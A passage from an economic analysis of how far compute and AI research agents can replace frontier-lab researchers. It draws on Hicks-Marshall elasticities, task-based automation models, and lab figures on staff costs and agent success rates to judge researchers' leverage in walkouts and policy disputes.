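The shortage matters so little because a lab that spends far more on compute than on researchers needs only slightly more compute to make up for losing a few of them. Such a small increase in demand hardly affects the price of compute. The calculation assumes, however, that all chips are equally useful for replacing a researcher. A lab that has committed most of its chips to a training run or to paying customers may struggle to find even that small amount at short notice.

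### What labs spend on staff and compute

Anthropic's filings for its stock market listing are the best recent source on the cost share. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026), the October filing shows that compute and infrastructure expense in the first half of 2026 was almost four times what it was a year earlier. An amended filing in November added the third quarter. Dina gives personnel costs of $1.857 billion for the second quarter, when compute cost about $5.5 billion, or 48 percent of revenue, and $1.711 billion for the third.

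Only a few other AI companies have published comparable figures. Epoch AI has taken them from the listing documents of two smaller Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, whose accounts separate research compute from the compute used to serve customers.

| Company and period | Staff | Compute | Staff as share of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, April–June 2026 | $1.86 billion | about $5.5 billion (all uses) | 25% |
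| Anthropic, July–September 2026 | $1.71 billion | $9.9 billion (all uses) | 15% |
| MiniMax, January–September 2025 | $48 million | $142 million (research only) | 25% |
| Z.ai, January–June 2025 | $72 million | $183 million (research only) | 28% |

Labor is a small share of Anthropic's costs even though its employees are very expensive. Kabir (2026), in *Anthropic’s employee bill hit $1.7 billion in one quarter*, calculates an average cost of $106,920 per employee per month.

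The fall in the staff share from 25 to 15 percent in a single quarter is weak evidence that agents were replacing staff. Personnel costs fell because some stock options had fully vested, and the compute bill included the expensive short-term capacity. Over a full year the two costs grew at more similar rates. Anthropic's quarterly personnel cost rose 3.5-fold in the year to September 2026, while *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You, 2026) finds that compute spending grows roughly fourfold a year. If both trends continued, the staff share would decline fairly slowly.

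None of these percentages is exactly s, the share of total research cost that goes to researchers. The staff figures include salespeople and lawyers, which makes the share too high, and Anthropic's compute figures include serving customers, which makes it too low. Stock made up $1.1 billion of the $1.711 billion, and without it Anthropic's staff share would be about 6 percent. For a frontier lab, s could plausibly be anywhere from 5 to 25 percent.

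### When a small cost share protects workers

Workers are supposed to be protected when their pay is a small share of costs, because their employer hardly notices a raise. Plasterers account for a small part of the cost of a house, so a builder can pay them 10 percent more without losing many buyers. A 10 percent raise for everyone at Anthropic would have cost about $171 million in the third quarter of 2026, or 1 percent of revenue. On this reasoning, researchers should become better protected as compute takes up more of the budget.

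But the law holds only if η exceeds σ, that is, if customers can switch away from the product more easily than the employer can switch away from the workers. If σ is larger, a smaller cost share makes demand for the workers more elastic. The table shows both cases, with η set at 1.

| σ | Wage elasticity if s = 0.20 | Wage elasticity if s = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.44 | 0.34 |
| 2.6 | 2.28 | 2.52 |

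With σ at 0.3, a 10 percent raise eliminates 3.4 percent of researchers' jobs at the smaller share, down from 4.4 percent at the larger one. With σ at 2.6, the smaller share increases the loss from 23 percent to about 25 percent.

Economists have known of this exception since Hicks but have struggled to explain it. In *Revisiting Marshall's Third Law* (2009), Saul Hoffman recalls that after nearly three decades of teaching labor economics, he could not explain it when his graduate students asked. He argues that the usual textbook account describes a different situation from the one in the law.

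The amount of compute needed to make up for lost researchers helps explain the exception. Suppose a lab has divided its budget so that the last dollar spent on researchers adds as much research as the last dollar spent on compute. If researchers account for 20 percent of costs, losing a tenth of them reduces output by about 2 percent, and the lab can restore it with about 2.5 percent more compute. If they account for 5 percent, it needs only about 0.5 percent more compute. So when researchers' cost share is small, more of any given change in the ratio of compute to researchers comes from cutting researchers, and less from adding compute. When σ is high, this outweighs the benefit to researchers of being a small share of costs.

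The assumption about the budget may well be wrong, because researchers who bargain individually may be paid much less than the value they add. Their share of costs would then understate how much a lab would lose without them.

The exception also depends on η, which nobody has measured for a frontier lab. If η were 4, it would exceed even the high value of σ, and the law would hold again. Reducing the cost share from 0.20 to 0.05 would then lower the wage elasticity only from 2.88 to 2.67, so demand for researchers would still be very elastic. When s is small, the formula gives nearly all the weight to σ, so the elasticity depends far more on how easily a lab can replace researchers than on how its customers respond to prices.

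The comparison between σ and η also determines what happens when agents get cheaper and researchers have asked for nothing. Angrist gives a companion formula for the effect of the other input's price:

percentage change in demand for researchers = (1 − s)(σ − η) × percentage change in the price of the other input

With s at 0.20 and η at 1, a 10 percent fall in the price of compute and agents reduces demand for researchers by 12.8 percent if σ is 2.6. If σ is 0.3, the same price fall raises demand for them by 5.6 percent, because cheaper research leads the lab to do more of it and the extra work still needs people.

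### From pay to policy

One objection to using these laws here is that they concern wages and employment, while many disputes at the labs are about policy, such as whether the employer should turn down a military contract.

The laws can still apply if a policy concession counts as a rise in the cost of employing researchers. Suppose a lab spends $1 billion a year on researchers, who will stay only if it gives up a contract that earns $50 million a year in profit. Keeping them now costs $1.05 billion, the same as after a 5 percent raise. With a cost share of 0.20, the lab would want about 2 percent fewer researchers if σ is 0.3 and about 11 percent fewer if σ is 2.6. On this view, whatever makes it risky for staff to ask for more pay also makes it risky to ask for a change in policy. A concession also leaves the lab less money for raises, which is consistent with DeepMind's founders accepting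 less money in exchange for an ethics board.

This translation works poorly for a demand with a fixed cost. Giving up the contract costs $50 million whether the lab employs 1,000 researchers or 900, so dismissing a hundred of them saves none of that money. The lab therefore has a reason to replace the whole group making the demand, if it can, but not to cut jobs gradually. Whether it replaces them depends on the total cost of doing so, as in the concession rule from bargaining theory. The wage elasticity is a poor guide here because it describes small changes.

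The translation also fails when a policy raises the cost of research however the lab carries it out. Suppose staff win a rule that every experiment must pass a safety review, which adds 1 percent to the experiment's cost. If the rule also covers experiments run by agents, the lab can't avoid it by replacing researchers. The lab does η percent less research and uses proportionately less of both inputs, so σ doesn't matter. Demand for researchers might even rise if they have to carry out the reviews. A safety rule that covers agents too puts fewer staff jobs at risk than a raise that costs the lab the same amount.

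Other concessions change how easily the lab can replace people. Unions have long sought rules that limit substitution, and *Labor Demand Elasticities* mentions minimum crew sizes on railroad locomotives. Governments sometimes impose such rules too, as New York State does by requiring a lifeguard at every public swimming pool. A rule that a human researcher must approve every training run would similarly limit substitution by agents. Besides adding a cost for the lab, it would protect the staff's bargaining power later on, which is its main value to them. But employers can adapt. The chapter suggests that cities might build fewer but larger pools if lifeguards became more expensive, and a lab could similarly do fewer but larger training runs.

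Some of the staff's influence over policy does not depend on demand for their labor. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a special class of shares for employees other than the founders, which has no economic value but carries votes on certain limited matters. According to Mowshowitz, founders and employees can together overrule the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that can elect most of the company's directors. The Hicks-Marshall laws do not apply to these votes, though a lab that needs fewer employees may also have fewer of them voting.

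## Why partial automation can strengthen the researchers who remain

The Hicks-Marshall formulas include researchers and agents as two inputs to research, but they don't account for which tasks each does. The division of tasks matters when agents can do nearly all of a research project but the project fails without a few steps that only people can do. Each person who can do those steps then supports far more work than before, and a lab that loses these people also loses most of what its agents could have achieved.

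### Research as a set of tasks

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) models AI research as a range of tasks that a lab has to combine. Tadepalli uses this model to study whether AI progress could become self-sustaining, but it can also show how much a lab depends on its researchers.

Agents can do a share α (alpha) of the tasks, and only people can do the rest. The lab has L researchers, and its agents supply as much labor as X researchers would. On a task that agents can do, people and agents are interchangeable. The elasticity σ now describes how well extra work on one task makes up for too little on another. Tadepalli assumes that σ is below 1, which makes the tasks complements. For example, a thousand well-run experiments are of little use if nobody can tell which results are real.

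If the lab assigns its people and agents to get as much research done as possible, all the researchers work on human-only tasks and the agents do everything else. Output is then:

output = [α^(1/σ) × X^((σ−1)/σ) + (1 − α)^(1/σ) × L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

When σ is 0.5, this becomes much simpler:

output = 1 ÷ (α²/X + (1 − α)²/L)

The two terms in the brackets represent bottlenecks. The first is large when agents supply too little labor for the tasks they can do, and the second when too few people are available for the human-only tasks. Reducing the smaller term hardly helps.

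### A walkout by 95 researchers

Suppose a lab has 100 researchers, and its agents supply as much labor as 10,000 more. Then 95 of the 100 leave. The table shows how much the lab loses at different levels of automation. Every column except the last uses a σ of 0.5.

| Tasks agents can do | Output with 100 researchers | Output with 5 | Fall in output | Output added by one more researcher | Fall in output if σ = 2 |
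|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100 | 5 | 95% | 1 | 95% |
| 50% | 396 | 20 | 95% | 4 | 14% |
| 90% | 5,525 | 481 | 91% | 31 | 5% |
| 95% | 8,677 | 1,694 | 80% | 19 | 3% |
| 99% | 10,100 | 8,474 | 16% | 1 | 2% |

If agents can do 90 percent of the tasks, output falls by 91 percent, because the five people who stay cannot do enough of the remaining tenth. If agents can do 99 percent, those five have so little left to do that they nearly keep up, and output falls by 16 percent.

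As automation increases, the output that one more researcher adds rises from 1 to about 30, then falls back to about 1. At 90 percent automation, an extra researcher relieves a bottleneck that limits the work of 10,000. At 99 percent, a hundred people are enough for the few human-only tasks, and another is worth no more to the lab than one more unit of agent labor.

If the lab paid each researcher the value that the last one hired added, researchers' pay would rise about thirtyfold as automation went from zero to 90 percent, even though their share of the value of output would fall from 100 to 55 percent. So a falling cost share, like the one in Anthropic's accounts, does not show that researchers are losing bargaining power.

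Other models also predict that partial automation can help the people who remain. In *O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026), the qualities of the tasks multiply, so doing one task badly spoils the whole product. When a machine takes over a task, workers spend the saved time on their other tasks. Labor income can rise because automation makes the remaining bottleneck tasks more valuable. *Automation, Partial and Full* (Growiec, 2021) finds that automating some steps of a complex task raises demand for human work on the others, while automating all of them lowers that demand.

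The gain differs for individuals and the group. At 90 percent automation, the lab loses about 31 units of output when the first researcher resigns, but 5,044 when 95 walk out together, or 53 per person. At 99 percent, it loses 1 unit when the first researcher resigns and 17 per person in the walkout. Researchers who bargain alone therefore lose their leverage earlier than those who bargain together. Since each researcher here adds less when the others are at work, Horn and Wolinsky would expect them to organize jointly.

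These results depend on σ. Tadepalli does not consider values above 1, but the formula still works for them. If σ is 2, the walkout at 90 percent automation reduces output by only about 5 percent, because abundant agent work makes up for the missing human work. The lab still loses more in absolute terms than it would have without agents, 475 units instead of 95, because it now produces so much more. But a lab racing rivals with similar agents probably cares more about the percentage, and a 5 percent loss would hardly change its position. The staff's leverage would then fall almost as soon as agents became useful.

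### How quickly leverage could collapse

If tasks are complements, leverage can rise for a long time and then collapse. *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) applies the same formula to a whole economy, with machines and other capital in place of agents. In one example, capital is ten times as plentiful as labor and σ is 0.2. Wages climb faster and faster until machines can do about 80 percent of tasks. When machines can do about 83 percent, wages begin to fall, eventually losing roughly 85 percent of their value, so workers who judged their prospects by recent raises would be most confident just before the drop.

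The collapse can happen before full automation. In Tadepalli's model, human labor stops being scarce when α reaches X ÷ (L + X), which is just over 99 percent in the example. Beyond that point the lab has more researchers than its human-only tasks need, so some of them go back to work that agents can do.

Better agents can delay the collapse. Tadepalli distinguishes capability, the share of tasks that agents can do, from efficiency, the amount of work they get out of each unit of computing power. Greater efficiency raises X and makes the remaining researchers more valuable. If agent labor in the example were worth 1,000,000 researchers instead of 10,000, an extra researcher would add the most at 99 percent automation instead of 90, and a walkout at 99 percent would cut output by 91 percent instead of 16. Korinek and Suh similarly describe wages as depending on a race between automation and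 capital accumulation. In one scenario, wages collapse after a burst of automation and recover once there is enough capital to make labor scarce again. Researchers could regain leverage in the same way if some tasks still required humans.

Tadepalli's estimates suggest that the decline could be quick. Each time the length of task that agents can complete doubles, they take over about 60 percent of the remaining human-only work. If the lab starts at 90 percent automation and its supply of agent labor stays the same, the share of output lost in the walkout would fall from 91 percent to about 74 percent after one doubling, a third after two and less than 8 percent after three. At the pace Tadepalli uses, three doublings take about 13 months. More efficient agents would slow this decline, and the 60 percent figure is very uncertain, since Tadepalli's range of inputs gives anything from about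 30 to 73 percent. The estimate also assumes that agents fail at tasks because the tasks are long, but choosing a research direction may be hard for them for other reasons.

A lab might also never automate the last few tasks, because doing so could cost more than paying people. *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (2026) finds that, of the work computer vision could do, a single firm could profitably automate only 10.8 percent, measured by what the workers earn, and most of that automation would be partial. The fixed cost of developing a system is usually too high for one firm to recover. This offers lab researchers little reassurance, because their employers are developing research agents anyway, can sell similar agents to customers, and would save far more per person than most firms.

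### Covering for the people who leave

The example assumes that only five researchers stay, but a strike or mass resignation might attract fewer people, and managers who used to do research could return to it. At 90 percent automation, output falls by 69 percent if 20 researchers stay and by 36 percent if 50 stay. Without agents, losing half the researchers would have halved output, so a walkout by half the staff does proportionately less damage than before automation. The formula ignores the other work that managers would have to neglect if they stepped in.

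A more serious weakness is the assumption that agents contribute nothing to human-only tasks. In a dispute, the lab might temporarily accept work below its usual standard. If agents could do these tasks at 1 percent of their usual productivity, output would barely change while all the researchers were working. During the walkout at 90 percent automation, however, the lab could move about half its agents to these tasks, and output would fall by a little under half instead of by 91 percent. The researchers' leverage therefore depends heavily on agents being almost useless at the remaining tasks.

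The model also leaves out the computing power that experiments need, as Tadepalli acknowledges. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) lists compute as another limit on progress, one that may matter more as other bottlenecks ease. If a lab already has more good ideas than it has the chips to test, it can lose some of the people who produce ideas without its research slowing much.

### Whether researchers become easier to swap

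Agents may make a researcher easier or harder to replace, depending on which tasks the agents take over. Autor and Thompson (2025), in *Expertise*, compared changes in tasks, pay and employment across 303 US occupations between 1980 and 2018. When automation removed the less expert tasks, pay rose and employment fell relative to other occupations, because fewer people were qualified for the remaining work. The opposite happened to pay and employment when automation removed the more expert tasks.

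They illustrate this with two kinds of clerk who both did a lot of routine work. Computers took over basic bookkeeping from accounting clerks, leaving them with problems that needed specialized knowledge. Their average pay rose from about $13 to $18 an hour after inflation, while their numbers fell from 1.62 million to 1.11 million. Inventory clerks lost the more demanding part of their job and were left with tasks such as counting and stocking. Their pay fell from about $14.30 to $12.43, while their numbers nearly tripled. Thompson told MIT Sloan that taxi drivers' knowledge of local streets similarly lost its value when GPS arrived.

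At the labs, agents have so far mostly taken over coding, debugging and running experiments. If that leaves researchers with the work that requires the most experience, fewer outsiders will be able to replace them. But agents might learn to choose good experiments while people still have to approve spending or sign off on results. The lab would then need people, but it could choose from many more candidates.

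Agents may also shorten the time a new hire needs to learn how a lab works. OpenAI reports that agents are good at troubleshooting its internal research infrastructure. Several teams that held office hours to help researchers with their experiments saw attendance decline in 2026, and one stopped holding them. Newcomers who can get this help from an agent depend less on experienced colleagues, which makes those colleagues easier to replace. Agents are less able to pass on knowledge that nobody wrote down, such as why a lab abandoned a promising idea.

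### Which staff keep leverage longest

Junior staff seem more exposed to automation than senior staff. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the company's less experienced employees carry out tasks that others specify, while its most senior people decide which problems are worth working on. Its Claude models already match or outperform skilled people at running a well-specified experiment, but are still much worse at choosing goals. OpenAI says that people set its research priorities and judge which results to pursue, and that high-level planning makes up very little of what its agents produce.

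Demand for junior researchers could nevertheless grow before it shrinks. *AI and the Research Team* (Fourie, 2026) models a team in which a leader supplies judgment and the other members carry out the work. Cheaper AI lets the leader take on more projects, but each project needs fewer people. With Fourie's benchmark values, the number of members grows about 6.5-fold by the time AI covers 93 percent of their tasks. If AI can eventually do all of their tasks, the number then falls toward zero, leaving only the leader, who directs machines. If more than about 7 percent of the tasks will always need a person, the team never shrinks.

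The leader does much better. In the same example, what remains after paying for the team's work grows about 32-fold as AI coverage goes from zero to complete, and it never declines. This assumes that AI never supplies judgment and that a leader can hire any number of people at a fixed rate of pay. Labs can't do that with top researchers, so extra demand for them would probably raise their pay more than it would enlarge teams.

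Fourie found no detectable effect on the number of authors per paper among 2,279 academic research leaders through 2025. This is a weak test because researchers' use of coding agents only began to surge in late December of that year.

Senior researchers will keep their advantage only if research still needs human judgment, and the evidence on that is mixed. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) gave AI models and human experts the same eight research problems. Participants designed experiments and interpreted the results, while a separate agent wrote all the code. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, used computing time about 2.3 times as efficiently as the best human attempts (95 percent confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). So people whose main skill is designing and interpreting experiments are not safe just because they no longer write code. But the problems were chosen in advance, and participants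 got quick feedback.

Agents do worse when they have to choose what to investigate. Kanke (2026), in *rTaste*, had six models propose experiments based on recent papers and rank their own proposals. A panel of AI models that included two of the six rated 194 of the 415 proposals sound, valuable and new. But Kanke found no evidence that an agent's top-ranked proposal was better than the one it wrote first. *IdeaTaste* (2026) compared agents' proposals with the research people later published. The agents picked many of the same directions but seldom proposed the same concrete approaches, and the ideas that differed from the published work tended to be weaker.

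These results suggest that agents can help choose a research direction as well as carry out the research. They can often identify a promising area, and they can improve an experiment when results come back quickly. They seem weakest at deciding in advance which specific approach deserves a large investment. Researchers who are good at that will probably keep their leverage longer than those who run experiments or interpret routine results, though this advantage may not last. Anthropic compared its models with its own researchers at 129 points where a researcher had taken a wrong turn. A Claude model acting as judge preferred the AI's next step in 51 percent of cases for the best model of November 2025 and 64 percent for a model from April 2026. The comparison favored the models because it included only points where the researcher had gone wrong, so the improvement between models is more informative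 than either percentage.

Leverage could end up with very few people. When workers differ in skill in Korinek and Suh's model, a shrinking group of "superstars" earns ever more while most workers lose out. A lab that depends on ten people can negotiate with each of them privately and may find it cheaper to raise their pay than to change a policy. Fourie warns that with fewer juniors, fewer people would learn judgment by doing research. The remaining experts might then become even harder to replace.

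Research directors and executives will probably keep their positions longest, because they set goals, answer for results and decide whom to replace. A lab might sideline other researchers well before dismissing them, by giving agents more of the important work. Some senior people share their colleagues' concerns. OpenAI's chief scientist, for example, signed the July statement on pacing AI development. But executives helped make many of the policies that staff object to, so their leverage is a poor substitute for that of the researchers below them.

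## How far compute and AI agents replace researchers

How much a walkout would hurt a lab depends heavily on σ, and the examples so far have assumed values for it. There is some evidence about its real value, but it covers two questions that people often treat as one. The first is whether a lab with fewer researchers can make as much progress by using more computing power to run more experiments. The second is whether AI agents can do the researchers' work.

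Whether compute can replace researchers is a separate question from whether AI agents can, but the two are easy to confuse because experiments and agents run on the same chips. A lab could have agents as good as its best researchers and still lack the chips to test their ideas, or have plenty of chips and nobody, human or AI, who knows what to test.

### Compute and staff at four labs

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, were the first to estimate σ between compute and research labor at frontier labs. They collected figures for OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024, with each observation covering one company in one year. Their tables report 27 observations, but the years they list for each company add up to 25.

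The method relies on prices. Over the decade, compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay. A lab that wants a given amount of research for the least money will respond by using more compute per employee, and the strength of that response reveals σ:

ln(research compute ÷ staff) = constant + σ × ln(wage ÷ price of compute)

The logarithms (ln) make σ a ratio of percentage changes. Each company gets its own constant, so a lab that has always used compute heavily does not distort the result. Whitfill and Wu estimate σ at 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34. At that value, if the relative price of compute halves, a lab uses about six times as much of it per employee. Its compute bill per employee triples, so spending shifts from people to compute, as happens when two inputs are substitutes.

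An alternative version of the estimate measures research compute by the number of frontier-scale experiments a lab can run with it. An idea that works in a small model may fail in a large one, so researchers may need experiments close to the size of the lab's biggest models, which keep growing. This version adds the compute that the lab uses to train its main models to the equation, and the estimate of σ falls to −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. A negative σ is impossible in the model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that a lab needs people and experiments in fixed proportions.

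Both estimates can describe the same purchases. Suppose again that the price of compute halves and the lab uses six times as much per researcher, but that training a frontier model now also takes six times as much compute. A frontier-scale experiment then costs three times what it did, and the lab runs exactly as many per researcher as before. An estimate that counts chips shows the lab buying far more of something that got cheaper, while one that counts experiments shows it buying the same number at triple the price, as a buyer would if it had no substitute.

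The right count depends on how well small experiments predict what happens in large models, and Whitfill and Wu do not claim to know. They say the simple version is supported by better data. But if that version were correct, adding training compute to the equation should not have changed σ, and it changed σ drastically.

### Problems with the data

The weakest figure is research compute, which the labs do not publish. Whitfill and Wu took a press report that OpenAI spent one dollar on research compute for every three on training in 2024, and applied that ratio to every lab in every year. The constant term absorbs the error if the true ratio is different but stable, but both estimates could be wrong if it changed over time. The problem is worse for the frontier version, because a fixed ratio means that the number of frontier-scale experiments never changes, even though it should respond to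 prices.

One reason to doubt the ratio is an Epoch AI estimate, cited in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026), that only 10 percent of OpenAI's research and development compute went to final training runs in 2024. "Training" may mean something broader in the press report, but the two figures are nearly opposite.

The staff figures have problems too, since headcounts do not separate researchers from product and operations staff. Reliable pay data exist only for DeepMind up to 2023 and for OpenAI from 2016 to 2018, when it was a nonprofit. Whitfill and Wu estimated the rest from job advertisements, salary websites and news reports, assuming that salary always makes up 40 percent of total pay. They also had to guess which chips each lab used each year.

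Pay and compute use may also rise together for reasons other than substitution. If researchers became better at using compute, for example, labs would both pay them more and give them more chips, which would look like substitution in the equation. Whitfill and Wu tried to correct for this by using local wages for skilled workers to predict what each lab had to pay, and got 2.77 and 0.13, close to their original estimates.

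Other checks changed the first estimate more. Using only data from 2020 onward reduced it to 1.49, and calculating compute prices differently reduced it to 0.89. Whitfill and Wu call the results with recalculated prices qualitatively similar, but 0.89 would make compute and researchers complements rather than substitutes.

### How much compute would make up for lost researchers

For bargaining, though, it matters less whether σ is above or below 1 than how close it is to zero. Suppose researchers account for 20 percent of a lab's research costs and half of them leave. If the lab's spending reflects what each input adds, the standard formula gives these results:

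| σ | Fall in research if compute stays the same | Extra compute needed to make up for it |
|---|---|---|
| 2.58 | 11% | 14.5% |
| 0.89 | 13% | 20% |
| 0.3 | 22% | no amount is enough |

A lab whose compute spending grows fourfold a year, roughly Anthropic's pace, increases that spending by 20 percent in about seven weeks. At either of the higher values, replacing half the researchers with compute would therefore delay the lab only modestly. At a value of 0.3, no amount of extra compute could replace them, and the frontier estimate is even lower.

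The formula is not very reliable for a lab that loses half its researchers at once, because nobody has observed such a loss. Staff numbers at OpenAI and Anthropic grew two- to threefold a year between 2022 and 2024, so the estimates come from labs that were adding people, and adding chips even faster. Replacing people with compute is probably harder in a month than over several years, because the remaining staff would have to reorganize the work before they could use more chips.

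An episode at OpenAI suggests that a lab can redirect compute within days. In August 2026, the company restricted experiments on its Astra models for security reasons, and the compute it allotted to them fell by 59 percent in the following week. About 85 percent of the freed compute went to other models. But staff reported that researchers found the new uses for it, and a lab in the middle of a walkout would have fewer researchers to do so.

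### Better experiments

Cunningham and colleagues describe the findings on σ as inconclusive. Whitfill and Wu are among the coauthors, so they are partly judging their own work. The paper proposes that a lab give its teams randomly chosen amounts of labor and experimental compute and compare their progress. This would be expensive. Varying the amount of AI labor instead of human labor would be cheaper, but it would measure something different unless agents and people do the same work.

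The cheapest proposal is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, with twice the compute, and with twice both. If doubling either alone would achieve little but doubling both would achieve a lot, the two are complements. The answers would have to be precise, because with the 20 percent cost share used above, doubling only the researchers adds about 8 percent to research effort if σ is 0.3 and 18 percent if it is 2.58. Managers may not be able to tell these apart. Asking what they would lose with half the researchers would also help in assessing leverage, but none of the proposed questions covers this.

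### Productivity gains and what they leave out

Cunningham and colleagues also estimate how much AI raises research productivity, to judge whether AI progress could soon sustain its own acceleration. They measure models on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. By their rough calculation, acceleration would sustain itself if each extra point on the index raised research productivity by at least 15 percent.

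Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the actual productivity gain is about 9 percent per point of model improvement. They start from reports by Anthropic staff in the spring of 2026 that Claude made them about four times as productive. Models had gained 16 points since February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown any benefit, and a 9 percent gain compounded 16 times is roughly a fourfold increase. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, but also that the gain per point has been growing.

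Self-reports like these deserve some suspicion. In a review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) found that a staff survey provided little evidence about the overall level of risk, partly because of its small sample and question framing. In METR's own survey of technical workers, which Cunningham and colleagues also cite, respondents reported gains of only 1.4 to 2 times.

Code merged per engineer at Anthropic rose roughly eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026, but this increase is hard to interpret. Kwa, in a post that others at METR dispute, argues that if work other than coding is a strict bottleneck, faster coding can increase the amount of code only up to a limit. For example, if that other work used to take half of an engineer's time, code output can at most double. An eightfold rise therefore suggests either that the other work isn't a strict bottleneck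 or that much of the extra code adds little.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives a broader measure, based on deep access to Anthropic's internal data. According to the summary in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times, and AI was probably responsible for most of the increase. METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration. But Anthropic redacted the analysis of the bottlenecks, along with most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The bottleneck analysis would probably be better evidence of how much the lab needs its researchers than anything now public.

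None of these figures measures the replacement cost, because they all describe people and AI working together. If Claude does nothing useful without the researcher, then losing someone who gets four times as much done with Claude also means losing four times as much work. In the bargaining example, a productivity gain raises what the lab and its staff produce together. Whether it also raises what the lab could produce during a stoppage depends on what agents complete alone.

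### What OpenAI's agents finish without help

In November 2026, OpenAI published estimates of how often agents completed the tasks that its researchers gave them without a person stepping in. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the main figures:

| Task | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Would take a person 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
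| Would take a person 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Monitoring training runs | no figure | 79% |
| Writing code that runs models for users | no figure | 25% |

Success on tasks of two to four hours doubled in seven months, and success on longer tasks grew even faster. But the contrast between the last two rows probably matters more for individual bargaining. A lab can fairly easily cover for someone who mostly watches training runs, but someone who writes the code that serves models to users is still hard to do without, even though most people would regard both jobs as technical work that AI is good at.

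OpenAI's researchers also use far more AI than they did a few months ago. The median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day at customer prices, up from just over $600 in mid-August. The heaviest users reached $23,000 a day, according to Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*. Over a month of 21 working days, the median comes to about $50,000 at customer prices, nearly half the average monthly cost of an Anthropic employee.

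High spending per researcher shows how much agent work one person directs, not that the person is becoming dispensable. If that person leaves, the spending is wasted or stops until a colleague takes over the agents. OpenAI's earlier figure of 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday has the same limitation. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* explains that the figure measures how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers they can replace.

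### From success rates to replacement

The 46 percent success rate covers only tasks that researchers chose to give agents, so it doesn't show that agents can replace almost half of a researcher. Researchers presumably keep many tasks they expect agents to fail at, which leaves agents with the work that suits them best. OpenAI's September analysis also left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain, and an AI classifier judged the rest. But as agents improve, researchers give them harder tasks, which can hold the success rate down even while agents take over more of the job.

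People also have to supervise the agents. In the six months before OpenAI's September report, people intervened at least once in over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. The November figures count only tasks without intervention, but a person still had to decide that each task was worth doing, describe it and use the result.

Finally, failures cost time:

human time per task = time to instruct and check + (1 − success rate) × time to do it by hand

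Suppose a person can do a task in three hours. Instructing an AI agent to do it takes 15 minutes and checking its work takes 30, and the person redoes the task if the agent fails. If the agent succeeds 46 percent of the time, the task takes about 2.4 hours of human time on average, a saving of 21 percent. The saving rises to 54 percent at a success rate of 79 percent and falls to zero at 25 percent.

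The same arithmetic applies to replacing a researcher. Suppose a researcher leaves and it takes six months to fill the post. If colleagues pass all of that person's work to agents at a success rate of 46 percent, the agents make up for about 1.3 of the six months. The colleagues have to find the remaining time or let the work wait. Agents therefore reduce the working time lost, but by much less than half. This estimate also assumes that the colleagues know everything the researcher knew. If they don't, they would be slower at both instructing the agents and checking their work.

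The calculation may be too pessimistic because it allows each agent only one attempt, and agents are cheap enough to try the same task several times. If attempts succeeded independently 46 percent of the time, at least one of three would succeed in 84 percent of cases. The gain is smaller in practice because an agent that misunderstands a task once will often misunderstand it again. Repeated attempts also help only if somebody can recognize the good one. Agents need very little supervision when an automatic test can do that, as with code that has to run faster, but when only an experienced person can tell, three attempts mean three times as much checking.

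### How much research Claude leads

Anthropic has published a figure that comes closer to measuring replacement. In September 2026, the company estimated that Claude had led 26 percent of its AI research and development work in August, up from under 1 percent in February, though people still supervised the work Claude led.

The level is hard to interpret because Anthropic based it on ratings by its own models. A model might overrate work by another version of itself, or miss a decision made in conversation. The growth is more informative than the level if the method stayed the same, since a constant bias would affect both months. Mowshowitz quotes an extrapolation by Benjamin Todd in which Claude leads Anthropic's internal research by mid-2027 and plausibly nears full automation by the end of that year. This assumes that the remaining work is no harder to automate than the first quarter of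 the work, which is doubtful if labs automate the easiest work first.

Work that Claude leads could make researchers easier to replace in a way that success rates don't measure. Much of the reasoning behind a researcher's project is in that person's head, whereas an agent's instructions, attempts and results are more likely to be on record, so another supervisor can take over with less delay. A lab that runs a quarter of its research this way may lose less knowledge with each departure. But if the supervisors are also the people who understand why a project matters, it can still stop when they leave.

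### Time horizons

Labs' own figures are hard to compare because each lab defines tasks differently. METR instead gives models from different companies the same tasks. As *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, METR first estimates how long each task takes a human expert, then fits a curve that predicts a model's chance of success from that time. A model's time horizon is the human completion time at which its predicted chance of success is 50 percent.

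*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that public models now reach time horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, up from about an hour in March 2025. On METR's tasks, which are mostly software, the horizon doubles about every 3.6 months.

Such long tasks are difficult to measure. In January 2026, METR (2026) had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and estimated the rest. The upper bound for Claude Opus 4.5 was 2.3 times the central estimate, and the trend depended somewhat on the mix of tasks. METR has since added longer tasks, but the exact number of hours is still less reliable than the finding that the number is growing fast.

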